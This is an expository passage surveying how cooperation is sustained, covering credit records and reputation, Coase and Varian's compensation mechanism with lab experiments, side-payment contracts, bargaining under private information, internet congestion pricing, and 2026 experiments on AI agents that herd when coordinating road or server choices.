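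A more detailed credit record can prevent lending. V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas studied lenders who can see exactly when a borrower defaulted within the last *T* periods. Nothing stops these lenders from lending to someone whose default is about to drop off the record, so a default that old goes unpunished. The next oldest default then goes unpunished too, and so on until no lending survives. If lenders see only *whether* a default occurred within those periods, lending is possible again.

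Cooperation also depends on who controls the record. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) let players choose whether to disclose signals about their past actions, and proved that cooperation breaks down when players are sufficiently long-lived. In most repeated games, by contrast, a longer future makes cooperation easier.

### When observers disagree

A shared record gives everyone the same opinion of a trader. Without one, observers have to judge from what they each saw, and they can't tell whether a refusal was justified without an opinion of the person refused. If A refuses to help B because A thinks B is a cheat, an observer who thinks well of B will think less of A, while one who shares A's view will not, so observers who disagree about B come to disagree about A too.

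Suppose everyone in a large population watches every encounter, and each observer independently misreads 1 percent of the moves. People help those they think are good and refuse those they think are bad. Observers judge each person only by their latest encounter. Under their strict rule, helping a good person or refusing a bad one is good, and anything else is bad.

At the start, everyone thinks well of everyone else. After 35 rounds, only about 75 percent of observers share the majority's opinion of any given person, and people help one another in about 62 percent of encounters. After 100 rounds, agreement has fallen to 57 percent, so opinions of each person are split almost evenly, and people help in 51 percent of encounters. If all observers shared one record with the same 1 percent error rate, people would still help in 99 percent of encounters.

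The damage is smaller under a more lenient rule, in which only refusing to help a good person is bad. Observers who disagree about B still agree that it was fine for A to help B, so most encounters wipe out earlier disagreements about A, and refusals settle at about 2 percent. Both calculations assume that people keep following the rule, whatever it earns them. Gossip could help under either rule by bringing opinions back into line before they drift far apart.

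### Neighbors on a network

In many communities, people see and talk to only a few others. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who observe only their neighbors' actions and can send messages only to them. When a player defects, the neighbors see it and pass on the defector's name until everyone knows whom to punish. But a player along the way may suppress the news or accuse an innocent player.

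Whether such a player can succeed depends on the shape of the network. If five people stand in a line, the one in the middle controls what the people at the two ends learn about each other. In a ring, news can travel both ways around, so no single person can stop it. A network is 2-connected if it stays in one piece when any one player is removed.

Benso proves that the folk theorem holds, and so cooperation can be sustained, on every 2-connected network, meaning one that no single agent can cut in two. The proof requires that the players' payoffs can vary separately. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had already shown that the theorem can fail on any other network, depending on the payoffs. Particular games may still allow cooperation on a line, for example if each person's payoff depends only on dealings with neighbors, who can punish a defection themselves.

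In Benso's construction, every message carries a random number, which a player repeats when reporting that a neighbor has lied. Players who carry out a punishment are rewarded afterward. The proof assumes that messages are free, that everyone knows the network and the payoffs, and that only one player deviates at a time. Two players who lie together could defeat the construction, since removing two people is enough to split a ring network.

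In a model by Dean Karlan and colleagues that Wolitzky describes, a borrower who defaults on a loan loses friendships, and a mutual friend can vouch for a borrower the lender does not know. If the borrower's friendship with the go-between is worth $50 and the go-between's friendship with the lender is worth $30, the borrower can credibly promise to repay up to $30, the value of the weaker link. A second, separate chain of friends would add the value of its own weakest link. Karlan and colleagues tested the model in two shantytown communities in Lima, measuring friendship by the time people spent together. As the model predicts, direct and indirect ties mattered about equally for borrowing, and the importance of a chain depended largely on its weakest link.

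## Players who promise payments before they act: the compensation mechanism

An eBay seller behaves well to attract later customers. Two players who will never meet again, and whom nobody will rate, can still cooperate if each can make a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating.

### Bargaining over straying cattle

The idea that private payments can settle such conflicts is usually traced to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). In its example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbor's land and eat the crops. The first steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, the second adds $2 of damage and the third adds $3. Suppose the rancher has room for three steers and earns $2.50 from each.

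If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage his cattle do, he keeps two steers, because the third would cost him $3. If the law lets his cattle roam, he would like to keep all three, but the third costs the farmer $3. The farmer can offer the rancher $2.75 to give it up, which leaves both better off. The rancher keeps two steers under either law, but the law affects whether he or the farmer ends up richer.

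Economists call this result the Coase theorem. According to *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005), the parties need well-defined property rights, costless bargaining and the same information. Coase thought that bargaining usually costs something, and that it then matters a great deal who holds the right.

### Paying for cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, each player is in the position of both the rancher and the farmer. Defecting gains a player 1 and costs the other player 2, so each can afford to buy the other's cooperation. Suppose each signs a binding promise to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. The payoffs become:

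| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns each player 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore cooperate, and the 1.5 each owes the other cancels out. A player gains by promising even if the other does not. If A promises 1.5 and B promises nothing, B cooperates and A defects. After A pays, each has 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would get without any promise.

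To choose the amount, A has to know how much B can gain by defecting, or at least an upper limit. Here B gains 1 whether A cooperates or defects. In other games, a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, and the promised payment has to exceed the larger gain to make cooperation the best choice in both cases.

Someone also has to enforce the promise, and the enforcer must be able to verify what each player did. If A sees B defect, A must be able to prove it to a court. Charness and colleagues cite construction and real estate, where the parties put up bonds or leave money with a neutral third party until the work is done. They also warn that firms could use such promises to collude. But an illegal cartel like the lysine producers' has no court to enforce them.

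Unlike players who rely on grim trigger, these players don't need to be patient, because a binding promise works even in a single encounter or in a round that everyone knows is the last.

### Varian's two stages

Self-interested players would not promise 1.5. If A does, B can promise just 1.1 and A will still cooperate, so B keeps the difference of 0.4. A can reason in the same way, and the only promises that neither player wants to change are exactly 1 each. With these promises, a player gets 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, whatever it does itself. The equilibrium therefore depends on players cooperating when they are indifferent. If the smallest possible payment is 0.01, there is a second equilibrium with promises of 1.01, in which both strictly prefer to cooperate.

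This exchange of promises is a simple case of the compensation mechanism. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) presents the mechanism for a much wider range of conflicts. In the first stage, the agents announce prices for one another's actions. In the second, each agent chooses its action, knowing what it will pay or receive.

Suppose a factory pollutes the water of a fishery. The factory's tenth unit of output is worth nothing to it, and each earlier unit is worth 1 more than the next, so it produces 10 units if nobody interferes. The damage from each additional unit rises with output, from 0 at the start to 5 at the fifth unit and 10 at the tenth. Each additional unit is worth more than the damage it causes until output reaches 5, so 5 is the efficient level.

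Each firm names a price per unit of output. The factory pays the price that the fishery names, and the fishery receives the price that the factory names. The factory also pays a penalty that grows with the gap between the two prices. The factory's announcement affects its own profit only through this penalty, so the factory tries to name the same price as the fishery.

The fishery chooses its price to influence how much the factory produces. If the fishery expects to receive 6 per unit, it wants the factory to produce until another unit would do 6 of damage. It therefore names a price of 4, at which the factory produces 6 units. But the factory then wants to lower its own price from 6 to match the fishery's 4. The two prices match only at 5, where the factory produces the efficient 5 units.

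The firms have to know how much damage the pollution does, but a regulator doesn't. Varian states that agents must know the size of the benefits and costs they impose on others. The factory has to predict the fishery's price, which it can do only if it knows what pollution costs the fishery.

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to find the right price without this knowledge. Varian considers a factory that copies the fishery's last price and a fishery that adjusts its price in whichever direction raises its profit. Suppose both prices start at 0, and each round the fishery changes its price by half the difference between the damage from the last unit and the compensation it receives for that unit. After ten rounds, both prices are within 0.2 of the correct 5. If the fishery makes the full adjustment each time, the prices keep cycling around 5. The method also relies on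 both firms following these rules, and a shrewder firm might do better by misleading the other.

### The mechanism in the laboratory

In 1999 James Andreoni and Varian published the first experimental test of the mechanism in a prisoner's dilemma. Charness and colleagues report that player 1 got 6 for mutual cooperation, 9 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Player 2's payoffs were 7, 11, 4 and 0. To offset the other's gain from defecting, player 1 had to promise at least 4 and player 2 at least 3. Since participants could promise only whole numbers, promises of 5 and 4 were also an equilibrium, and they made cooperation strictly better for both players.

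Participants cooperated 26 percent of the time without promises of payment and 50 percent of the time with them, although theory predicted that everyone would cooperate with them.

Charness and colleagues then tested three games in which the players' task was harder. In one, mutual cooperation paid 40 to player 1 and 52 to player 2 before any promised payments. If player 1 promised 12 and player 2 promised 16, player 1 would get 44 by cooperating with a cooperator and 40 by defecting. Against a defector, player 1 would get only 24 by cooperating and 28 by defecting. With these promises, neither player could gain by defecting against a cooperator, but a player who cooperated alone would still have done better by defecting, so each had to trust that the other would cooperate.

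The researchers held nine sessions, each with 16 students who played 25 rounds with changing partners. Many were graduate students or had very high grades, because the researchers wanted people likely to work out the equilibrium.

| | Cooperation without promises | Cooperation with promises |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

About two thirds of the pairs of promises were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Among these pairs, the size of the promises affected cooperation more than it should have in theory. Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when both promises exceeded the gain from defecting than when at least one only just matched it. Charness and colleagues compare a minimal promise to an insultingly low offer, which a player can reject without losing anything to punish the person who made it.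 People also cooperated more when the two promises were equal. The amount a player would have to pay had no detectable effect on that player's choice.

*Contracting in the trust game* (Bracht, 2010) found the same problem with minimal promises in a simpler setting. An investor can keep 2 or give it to an allocator, who receives 8. The allocator then either keeps everything or gives the investor half. A selfish allocator would keep the 8, so a wary investor does not invest. In a modified version of the game, the allocator can first make a binding promise to pay the investor for investing. A promise of 2 exactly covers the investor's loss.

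When allocators could promise up to 2, investors invested about half the time. When they could promise up to 3, investment rose to about 80 percent in the final rounds, compared with about a third when no promises were possible. Promises also seemed to replace generosity. Allocators shared the proceeds about 40 percent of the time when they could promise nothing, but only about 10 percent when they could promise 2 or more. In both experiments, players who promised as little as theory recommends often failed to get cooperation.

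### Promises that work as threats

So far, players could promise only to reward a particular helpful action. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) lets players make any promise, including one that depends on what the player making it does. Jackson and Wilkie found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

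*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff, 3, comes when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, and this is already an equilibrium. But player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 20 if that happens. Player 1 would then get −19 from that outcome, which is worse than the crash. Going straight is now player 1's best action whatever player 2 does, so player 2 does best to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1, player 2 gets 0 instead of 2, and player 1 never has to pay the 20.

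Although phrased as a gift, the promise works as a threat because it makes backing down too expensive for player 1. Player 2 could similarly promise to pay 20 if player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves. If both made their promises simultaneously, neither could afford to swerve, and they would crash.

Freely chosen promises therefore create a new dilemma before the original game begins. Varian's simple mechanism for the prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem by restricting what players can promise. Each player offers to pay the other for cooperating, and the payment doesn't depend on the payer's own action, so a player cannot use its promise to make one of its own actions more expensive than another.

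### Small promises made in stages

Geffner and colleagues propose limiting the size of promises instead. The players make binding promises in stages, and in each stage a player can add at most a small, fixed amount for any one outcome. Everyone sees the promises after each stage, and another stage follows only if all the players agree. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far.

In the main example, two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if both choose A, and both get −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. That total of 7 is the highest possible, but player 2 does better by choosing A whatever player 1 does, so both choose A and get 0.

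With a single unlimited promise, player 1 has no reason to offer player 2 a fair share. If player 1 chooses B, player 2 gets −2 from choosing A and −3 from choosing B. A promise of 1 raises the payoff from B to −2, which is just enough to make B acceptable. Player 2 would then be worse off than if nobody had promised anything.

Suppose instead that player 1 can add at most 1 to the promised payment per stage. Player 1 promises 1 more in each of six stages, so the payoffs when both choose B move from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2 after the first stage, and to 4 and 3 after the sixth. Both then choose B. If either player departs from this plan at any stage, both stop making promises and choose A, which gives each 0.

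The limit keeps this punishment available. When one player chooses A, the other loses 2 by switching from A to B, so promises of at most 1 cannot make the switch worthwhile. Without the limit, a player could make one large promise that removed the punishment and left the other with no good response. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up its weapons gradually so that neither becomes vulnerable to a sudden attack.

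If the limit is small enough, the players can provably reach the highest possible total and divide it in any way that leaves each of them better off than in the original equilibrium. Players may also promise to destroy some of their own payoff, which is sometimes necessary to make the chosen outcome stable.

The original equilibrium has to survive small changes in the payoffs. In one counterexample, two players get 5 each in an equilibrium and could get 6 each at another outcome. Both are indifferent between staying at the equilibrium and switching to another action, so player 1 can destroy it by promising even a tiny payment. This lets player 1 force an outcome that gives player 1 at least 9 and player 2 about 2.

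It is unclear how small the limit must be in practice. The proof guarantees that some limit works, but Geffner and colleagues expect that a limit calculated from it would be far smaller than necessary. Smaller limits require more stages, so the example above would take 600 stages with a limit of 0.01. The theorem also does not guarantee that players will choose this equilibrium, and since many divisions of the gains are possible, they may disagree about which to aim for. The players also have to know one another's payoffs in full, and Geffner and colleagues leave open what happens when they don't.

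### When costs and benefits are private

Suppose A gains 2 if B cooperates, as in the prisoner's dilemma used here, but A does not know what cooperating costs B. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If A promises an amount *x*, B cooperates with probability *x*/2, in which case A gains 2 − *x*. A's best promise is 1, which B turns down half the time. In each of those cases, cooperation would have been worth more to A than it cost B, but A could be sure of getting it only by promising the full 2, which would leave A with no gain.

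A fixed price of 2 would solve this problem if a custom or a law imposed it, because both players know that the deal is worth making. Often neither side knows whether it is. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. Their result also applies when one player wants to buy another's cooperation, where the seller's value is what the seller gives up by cooperating.

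Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure that a buyer and seller trade whenever the buyer values the object more, if both take part voluntarily and nobody outside adds money. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that their ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. It applies to Varian's two-stage mechanism and to any series of small promises.

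Each side can get a better price by seeming less eager. For trade to be efficient, a procedure has to reward both sides for revealing how much they want the deal, and together these rewards come to more than the deal is worth. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, efficient trade creates an average gain of 1/6, but the rewards would average 1/3 in total. An outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

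The standard way to bargain in this example is a sealed-bid auction. The buyer names a bid and the seller an asking price, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a buyer with value *v* bids

2*v*/3 + 1/12,

and a seller with cost *c* asks for

2*c*/3 + 1/4.

The bid is at least as high as the asking price only if *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. For instance, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 bids about 0.48, while a seller whose cost is 0.4 asks for about 0.52. They don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.2.

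The two trade in 28 percent of cases, although both could gain from trading in 50 percent. Because the missed deals are the least valuable ones, they still capture 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary procedure without outside money can do better in this example. But the same auction can also lead to no trade at all, because if the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks for 1, neither can gain by changing their own offer.

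George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that private information can almost entirely prevent large groups from agreeing on a shared project that they must pay for themselves. Suppose each resident of a town values a project at between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and the project costs 0.25 per resident. In a large town, the project is almost certainly worth about twice its cost. Yet if every resident must be willing to take part, the chance that the town goes ahead approaches zero as its population grows, whatever procedure it uses.

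One resident's statement hardly ever decides whether a large project goes ahead, so residents who value it highly can claim to value it little and pay less at almost no risk. In a large town, the most that residents will pay on average is therefore close to the lowest value anyone could have for the project, which here is zero. A government can avoid the problem by taxing residents whether they agree or not. Residents can also avoid it by signing an agreement before they learn how much they value the project, when none of them has anything to hide yet. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 how such an agreement can be efficient without outside money.

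### Contracts between learning programs

Computer programs can sign and carry out contracts much faster than people can. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues studied programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward (*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Before the programs act, one proposes a contract that transfers reward between them, depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if all of them accept.

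The right to refuse removes the danger that Jackson and Wilkie identified. In Chicken, player 2 would reject player 1's promise of 20. Geffner and colleagues find that a similar right to cancel promises allows efficient outcomes, but they regard it as unrealistic in most settings because it lets players void other people's binding contracts. When the players are programs in a shared environment, whoever runs the environment can build this right into its rules.

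Haupt and colleagues proved that if the programs can observe everything relevant and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible total reward. But the program that proposes the contract can keep nearly all the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could propose a contract that heavily fines any defector and charges B a fee of 1. Both would cooperate, A would get 3, and B would get 1, which is what B would get without a contract.

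Learning programs cannot judge a contract until they know how everyone will behave under it, so Haupt and colleagues trained the programs to act under many different contracts before teaching them to propose and accept contracts. In simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared stock of apples, the programs earned more in total with contracts than when each pursued its own reward without them. One contract charged programs for picking apples where few were left to regrow. The researchers chose the kinds of contract available in each simulation, so the programs had to settle only the amounts. Language models, which a later case covers, can write the terms themselves.

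*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Antoine Scheid and colleagues, 2024) studies two programs that play repeatedly without knowing in advance what any action is worth. One program's choices affect the other, and the affected program offers payments and gradually learns how much it takes to change those choices. Over many rounds, the two approach the highest possible total payoff, as Coase argued that fully informed neighbors would. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the program that receives the offers only learns which action pays best and never turns down a good offer to get a better one later.

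## Computers that share a network: congestion prices

A computer on the internet shares cables with thousands of others that change from second to second, so it can't bargain with them over payments as two neighbors could. *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (Kelly, 2003) points out that a sender knows only how much congestion and delay its own data meets, not how many links are on its path or how many others are using them.

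### The collapse of 1986

Computers send data over the internet in small packets. At each junction, a router holds incoming packets in a buffer until it can forward them, and discards any that arrive when the buffer is full. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets it gets. If an acknowledgment takes too long, the sender assumes the packet was lost and sends it again.

In October 1986, traffic between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the senders' software. Packets take longer to arrive when traffic is heavy, and senders with badly set timers mistook delayed packets for lost ones and sent them again. These duplicates used capacity when it was already short, which delayed other packets and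 led to more resending.

The remedy changed only the computers at the ends of the network. Each sender limits how many packets can be awaiting acknowledgment from the receiver, and this limit is called its window. The sender halves its window when it loses a packet and otherwise increases it by about one packet per round trip, the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgment. Jacobson and Karels also improved the timers and made each new connection start with a single packet.

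Packet loss is a usable signal of congestion because packets are seldom lost for any other reason. A sender gets no signal when capacity becomes free, so it has to keep increasing how much it sends. If two senders share a link equally and one stops, half the link stays idle until the other sends more. The increases are small because overloading a network is much easier than clearing it.

The rule also evens out the senders' shares. Suppose two senders with the same round-trip time have windows of 12 and 4 packets, and the link overflows at a total of 16. If both lose packets, their windows halve to 6 and 2. Each then adds one packet per round trip until the total is 16 again, with windows of 10 and 6. After the next overflow they climb back to 9 and 7. The gap halves with each overflow, although neither sender knows that the other exists.

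### From lost packets to prices

Jacobson and Karels designed their rule to keep the network from collapsing. A decade later, in *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) showed that generalized versions of the rule also solve the economic problem of dividing a network's capacity among users who value it differently.

Suppose each user has a utility function U(*x*), which gives the value in money of sending at rate *x*. More is always better, but each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The aim is to

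maximize U₁(*x*₁) + U₂(*x*₂) + …

while keeping the load on every link within its capacity. A planner who wanted to solve this directly would need to know everyone's utility function and set all the rates together.

Prices split the problem into pieces that each link and each user can solve alone. Every link has a price per unit of traffic. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, give a simple rule for adjusting it:

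new price = old price + γ × (load − capacity),

where γ is a small positive number and the price never goes below zero. The price therefore rises when the link is overloaded and falls when it has room to spare. Each user adds up the prices of all the links on its path and sends at the rate where one more unit would be worth exactly that sum, *p*:

U′(*x*) = *p*.

The link needs only its own load and capacity, and the user needs only *p* and its own utility function. Neither needs information about who the other users are, what they want or how patient they are.

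Once the prices stop moving, no other division of the capacity gives a higher total utility. Two users who share a single link face the same price, so an extra unit of capacity is worth the same to both, and moving a little from one to the other would not raise the total. Low and Lapsley proved that the rates approach this division from any starting point if γ is small enough. They extended the result to links and users that update at different times and act on old information, if the gaps between updates are not too long.

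Users with longer paths pay more per unit because they use capacity on more links. Suppose two links in a row each have a capacity of 12. One user needs both links, each link also has a user who needs only that one, and all three get utility log *x* from sending at rate *x*. The price on each link settles at 0.125. The user who needs both links pays 0.25 per unit and sends 4, while each of the others pays 0.125 per unit and sends 8.

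### One link and two users

The adjustment is easiest to follow on a single link with a capacity of 10 and two users, whose utilities are log *x* and 4 log *x* (natural logarithms). One more unit is worth 1/*x* to user 1 and 4/*x* to user 2, so at a price of *p* they send 1/*p* and 4/*p*. Suppose the price starts at 0.25 and γ is 0.02.

| Round | Price | User 1 sends | User 2 sends | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
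| 1 | 0.250 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 2.22 | 8.89 | 11.11 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 2.12 | 8.47 | 10.59 |
| 4 | 0.484 | 2.07 | 8.26 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 0.491 | 2.04 | 8.15 | 10.19 |

In the first round the link is overloaded by 10, so the price rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The price eventually settles at 0.5, where the users send 2 and 8 units. One more unit is then worth 0.5 to each of them. Their total utility is about 9.01, compared with 8.05 if they split the link equally.

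To choose γ, the system's designer needs at least a rough idea of how strongly users respond to the price, because the safe range depends on it. In this example, if γ is above 0.1, the price overshoots 0.5 and keeps swinging from one side to the other.

### Users who foresee their effect on the price

So far, both users have taken the price as given. That assumption is doubtful for user 2, who uses 80 percent of the link and could lower the price by asking for less.

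*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) studies what happens when users foresee this effect. In this version, each user names a payment, and the link divides its capacity in proportion to the payments. The price per unit is the total payment divided by the capacity. If the users in the example above take the price as given, they pay 1 and 4, which again gives a price of 0.5 and rates of 2 and 8.

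If user 1 keeps paying 1, however, user 2 does best to pay only 1.56. Its rate falls from 8 to about 6.1, which costs it 1.09 in utility but saves it 2.44. User 1 can then adjust its own payment. In the Nash equilibrium, each user who sends at a positive rate satisfies

U′(*x*) × (1 − *x*/capacity) = price.

The factor in brackets is there because buying more also raises the price of what the user already buys. The price drops to 0.2 and the users send 3.33 and 6.67. Total utility falls only from 9.01 to 8.79, but the link's revenue falls from 5 to 2. After their payments, both users are better off than when they took the price as given.

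Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that this kind of foresight never reduces total utility by more than a quarter of its maximum. The theorem assumes that every user's utility from sending nothing is at least zero. The logarithmic example doesn't meet this condition, because log *x* falls without limit as *x* approaches zero.

The loss can come arbitrarily close to a quarter. Suppose a link has a capacity of 1, one user values each unit at 1, and many small users value each unit at about 0.5. The best division gives the whole link to the first user, for a total value of 1. But once that user has half the link, the bracketed factor is 0.5, so another unit is worth only 0.5 to it after allowing for the higher price. The first user stops there and the small users take the rest, for a total value of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

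The same bound holds in a network where users bid separately for each link. A user with 1 percent of a link has little reason to hold back, because its bracketed factor is 0.99. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a home computer on a major cable takes prices as given, but less reasonable to assume this of a video company that fills much of the cable.

### Restraint without payment

On the real internet, senders don't pay these prices. The nearest equivalent is packet loss, which a sender running the 1988 rule treats as an order to slow down. According to Kelly, such a sender settles at a rate of roughly

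(1/*T*) × √(2/*q*),

where *T* is the round-trip time and *q* is the (small) probability that a packet is lost. If *q* quadruples, the rate halves, much as a buyer cuts back when the price goes up. But everyone responds in the same way, so someone making an urgent call cannot get more capacity than someone downloading a film. The formula also favors short distances, since doubling the round-trip time halves the rate.

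The network also does not force anyone to follow the rule. Kelly notes that its design leaves the endpoints with considerable responsibility for cooperating. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* gives a practical reason why the rule spread. Only a few operating systems needed changing, a small community of people could change them, and nothing inside the network had to change. Most users have since followed the rule without knowing about it, because it came with their computers.

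A sender who knows about the rule can gain by breaking it. Kelly describes a variant called MulTCP, in which one sender behaves like several. Suppose ten senders share a link equally and one starts to behave like two. Its share rises from 10 percent to 2/11, or about 18 percent. If all ten do the same, each gets 10 percent again, but the formula above implies that the link loses about four times as many packets. This is a social dilemma, and the senders cannot use grim trigger to escape it, because they don't know who is on the link or who broke the rule.

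In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues worked out what would happen if every sender adjusted its own rule to get as much data through as possible. The Nash equilibria were reasonably efficient with older methods of recovering from packet loss but very inefficient with newer ones, so improving the software had made the network more vulnerable to selfish senders. A simple change to the routers, based on a method called CHOKe, restored efficiency. In CHOKe, a router compares an arriving packet with one picked at random from its queue and drops both if they belong to the same flow. Greedy senders lose more packets because they have more in the queue, and the router does not have to keep records of individual senders.

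Large companies have since moved away from the old rule. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which estimates the capacity and delay of the path and, in its first version, largely ignores lost packets. The main alternative, CUBIC, cuts its window by 30 percent after a loss. Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, report that Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify adopted BBR mainly to send data faster. But this advantage shrinks as more senders switch. At some mixture of the two methods, no sender can gain by changing, so Mishra and colleagues predict that BBR will not fully replace CUBIC. Their model assumes that all senders have the same round-trip time.

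*A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) reports that in tests with ten senders on one link, BBR senders took more than their share, especially when they were in the minority. Part of the cause is a measurement error. About every ten seconds, a BBR sender almost stops for 200 milliseconds to let the buffer empty and measure the delay of a clear path. CUBIC senders do not stop, so their packets may still be in the buffer. In one experiment, the BBR sender overestimated the delay by about 34 percent and sent too much until the next measurement. Two rules can therefore divide a link unfairly even if each works well when all senders use it and no sender intends to take more than its share.

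### When nobody meters the harm

A link can adjust its price because its router can count packets and engineers know its capacity. Many other harms can't be measured so directly. In Kelly's account, the price at each level of load equals the cost of one more unit of traffic, so whoever sets a price for smoke or overfishing would need to estimate both the total amount and the damage from a little more. In Varian's mechanism, the factory and the fishery could name the prices themselves only because both knew the damage.

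Someone must also have the authority to set the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis assume that the link's manager charges everyone the same price and always sells the full capacity. An owner seeking profit might sell less at a higher price. If nobody can set a price, the users may have to watch one another and punish overuse, as the farmers and fishers in the next case do.

Wireless devices are an intermediate case, because a third party can measure the total harm only roughly. *Optimal Sequential Resource Sharing and Exchange in Multi-Agent Systems* (Xiao, 2014) studies devices that transmit on the same frequencies and interfere with one another. A local server estimates the total interference and sends a distress signal when the estimate exceeds a limit. No money changes hands. The devices decide when to transmit based on the history of these signals, as the firms in Green and Porter's model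 respond to a noisy market price. In some simulations, this method used the frequencies up to three times as efficiently as existing policies that ignored the history. As in other repeated games, the devices have to be patient, whereas users who respond to a price don't.

### AI agents that react alike

Users on Kelly's link can all respond to the same price in the same way, by sending a little less. Two 2026 experiments tested AI agents on problems where an efficient result requires different agents to make different choices.

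The first, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of agents on it. If 25 agents take each road, everyone needs 60 minutes. This split is the Nash equilibrium, because no agent can gain by switching, and it also gives the lowest average travel time. All the agents knew the rules and their own recent travel times. The researchers varied what else the agents learned before each choice.

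| Shared information | Median travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same, with a warning that others may now switch to it | 95 |

Without shared information, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. Telling them which road was less crowded split them almost evenly. Adding a one-sentence warning then put about 96 percent of them on the same road. The agents often said they expected other drivers to switch, and because nearly all of them stayed put for that reason, the other road remained almost empty.

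This was not an equilibrium, because with 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed about 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching alone. The agents still hadn't switched when the runs were extended to 100 rounds. The warning also discouraged Claude and Gemini models from taking the less crowded road, but they did not settle on one road as the GPT agents did. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning helped the GPT agents only a little, reducing the average from 95 to 86 minutes.

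Average travel time was lower when the agents did not all receive the same information. In groups of 20, it was 71 minutes when every agent saw yesterday's travel times and 65 minutes when 5 of the 20 received the warning instead. Agents who saw the times chose the less crowded road about 70 percent of the time, and warned agents chose it about 4 percent of the time. At those rates, about 54 percent of all agents would choose that road, close to an even split.

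People did not need the warning. Twelve groups of 20 stayed close to an even split with or without it. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, travel times averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 minutes for the people. These groups had a lower average travel time than groups made up only of agents, but anyone who let an agent choose for them would have had a much slower journey than those who chose for themselves.

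In the second experiment of *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), two computer servers replaced the roads, and each of 16 agents had one job to finish before a deadline. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down at first. Once it recovered, it could process six jobs per round, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as unavailable.

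The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. In one test, the researchers sent every job to B for two rounds and then let the 12 agents with unfinished jobs choose. Under the basic instructions, none tried A. When the researchers explained that A might recover and showed how old each part of the report was, 99 percent of the agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 tried it, compared with 58 percent of those running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The Luna agents completed more jobs in that round, 7.5 of a possible eight against 6.1 for Haiku, because enough of them stayed with B to keep both servers busy.

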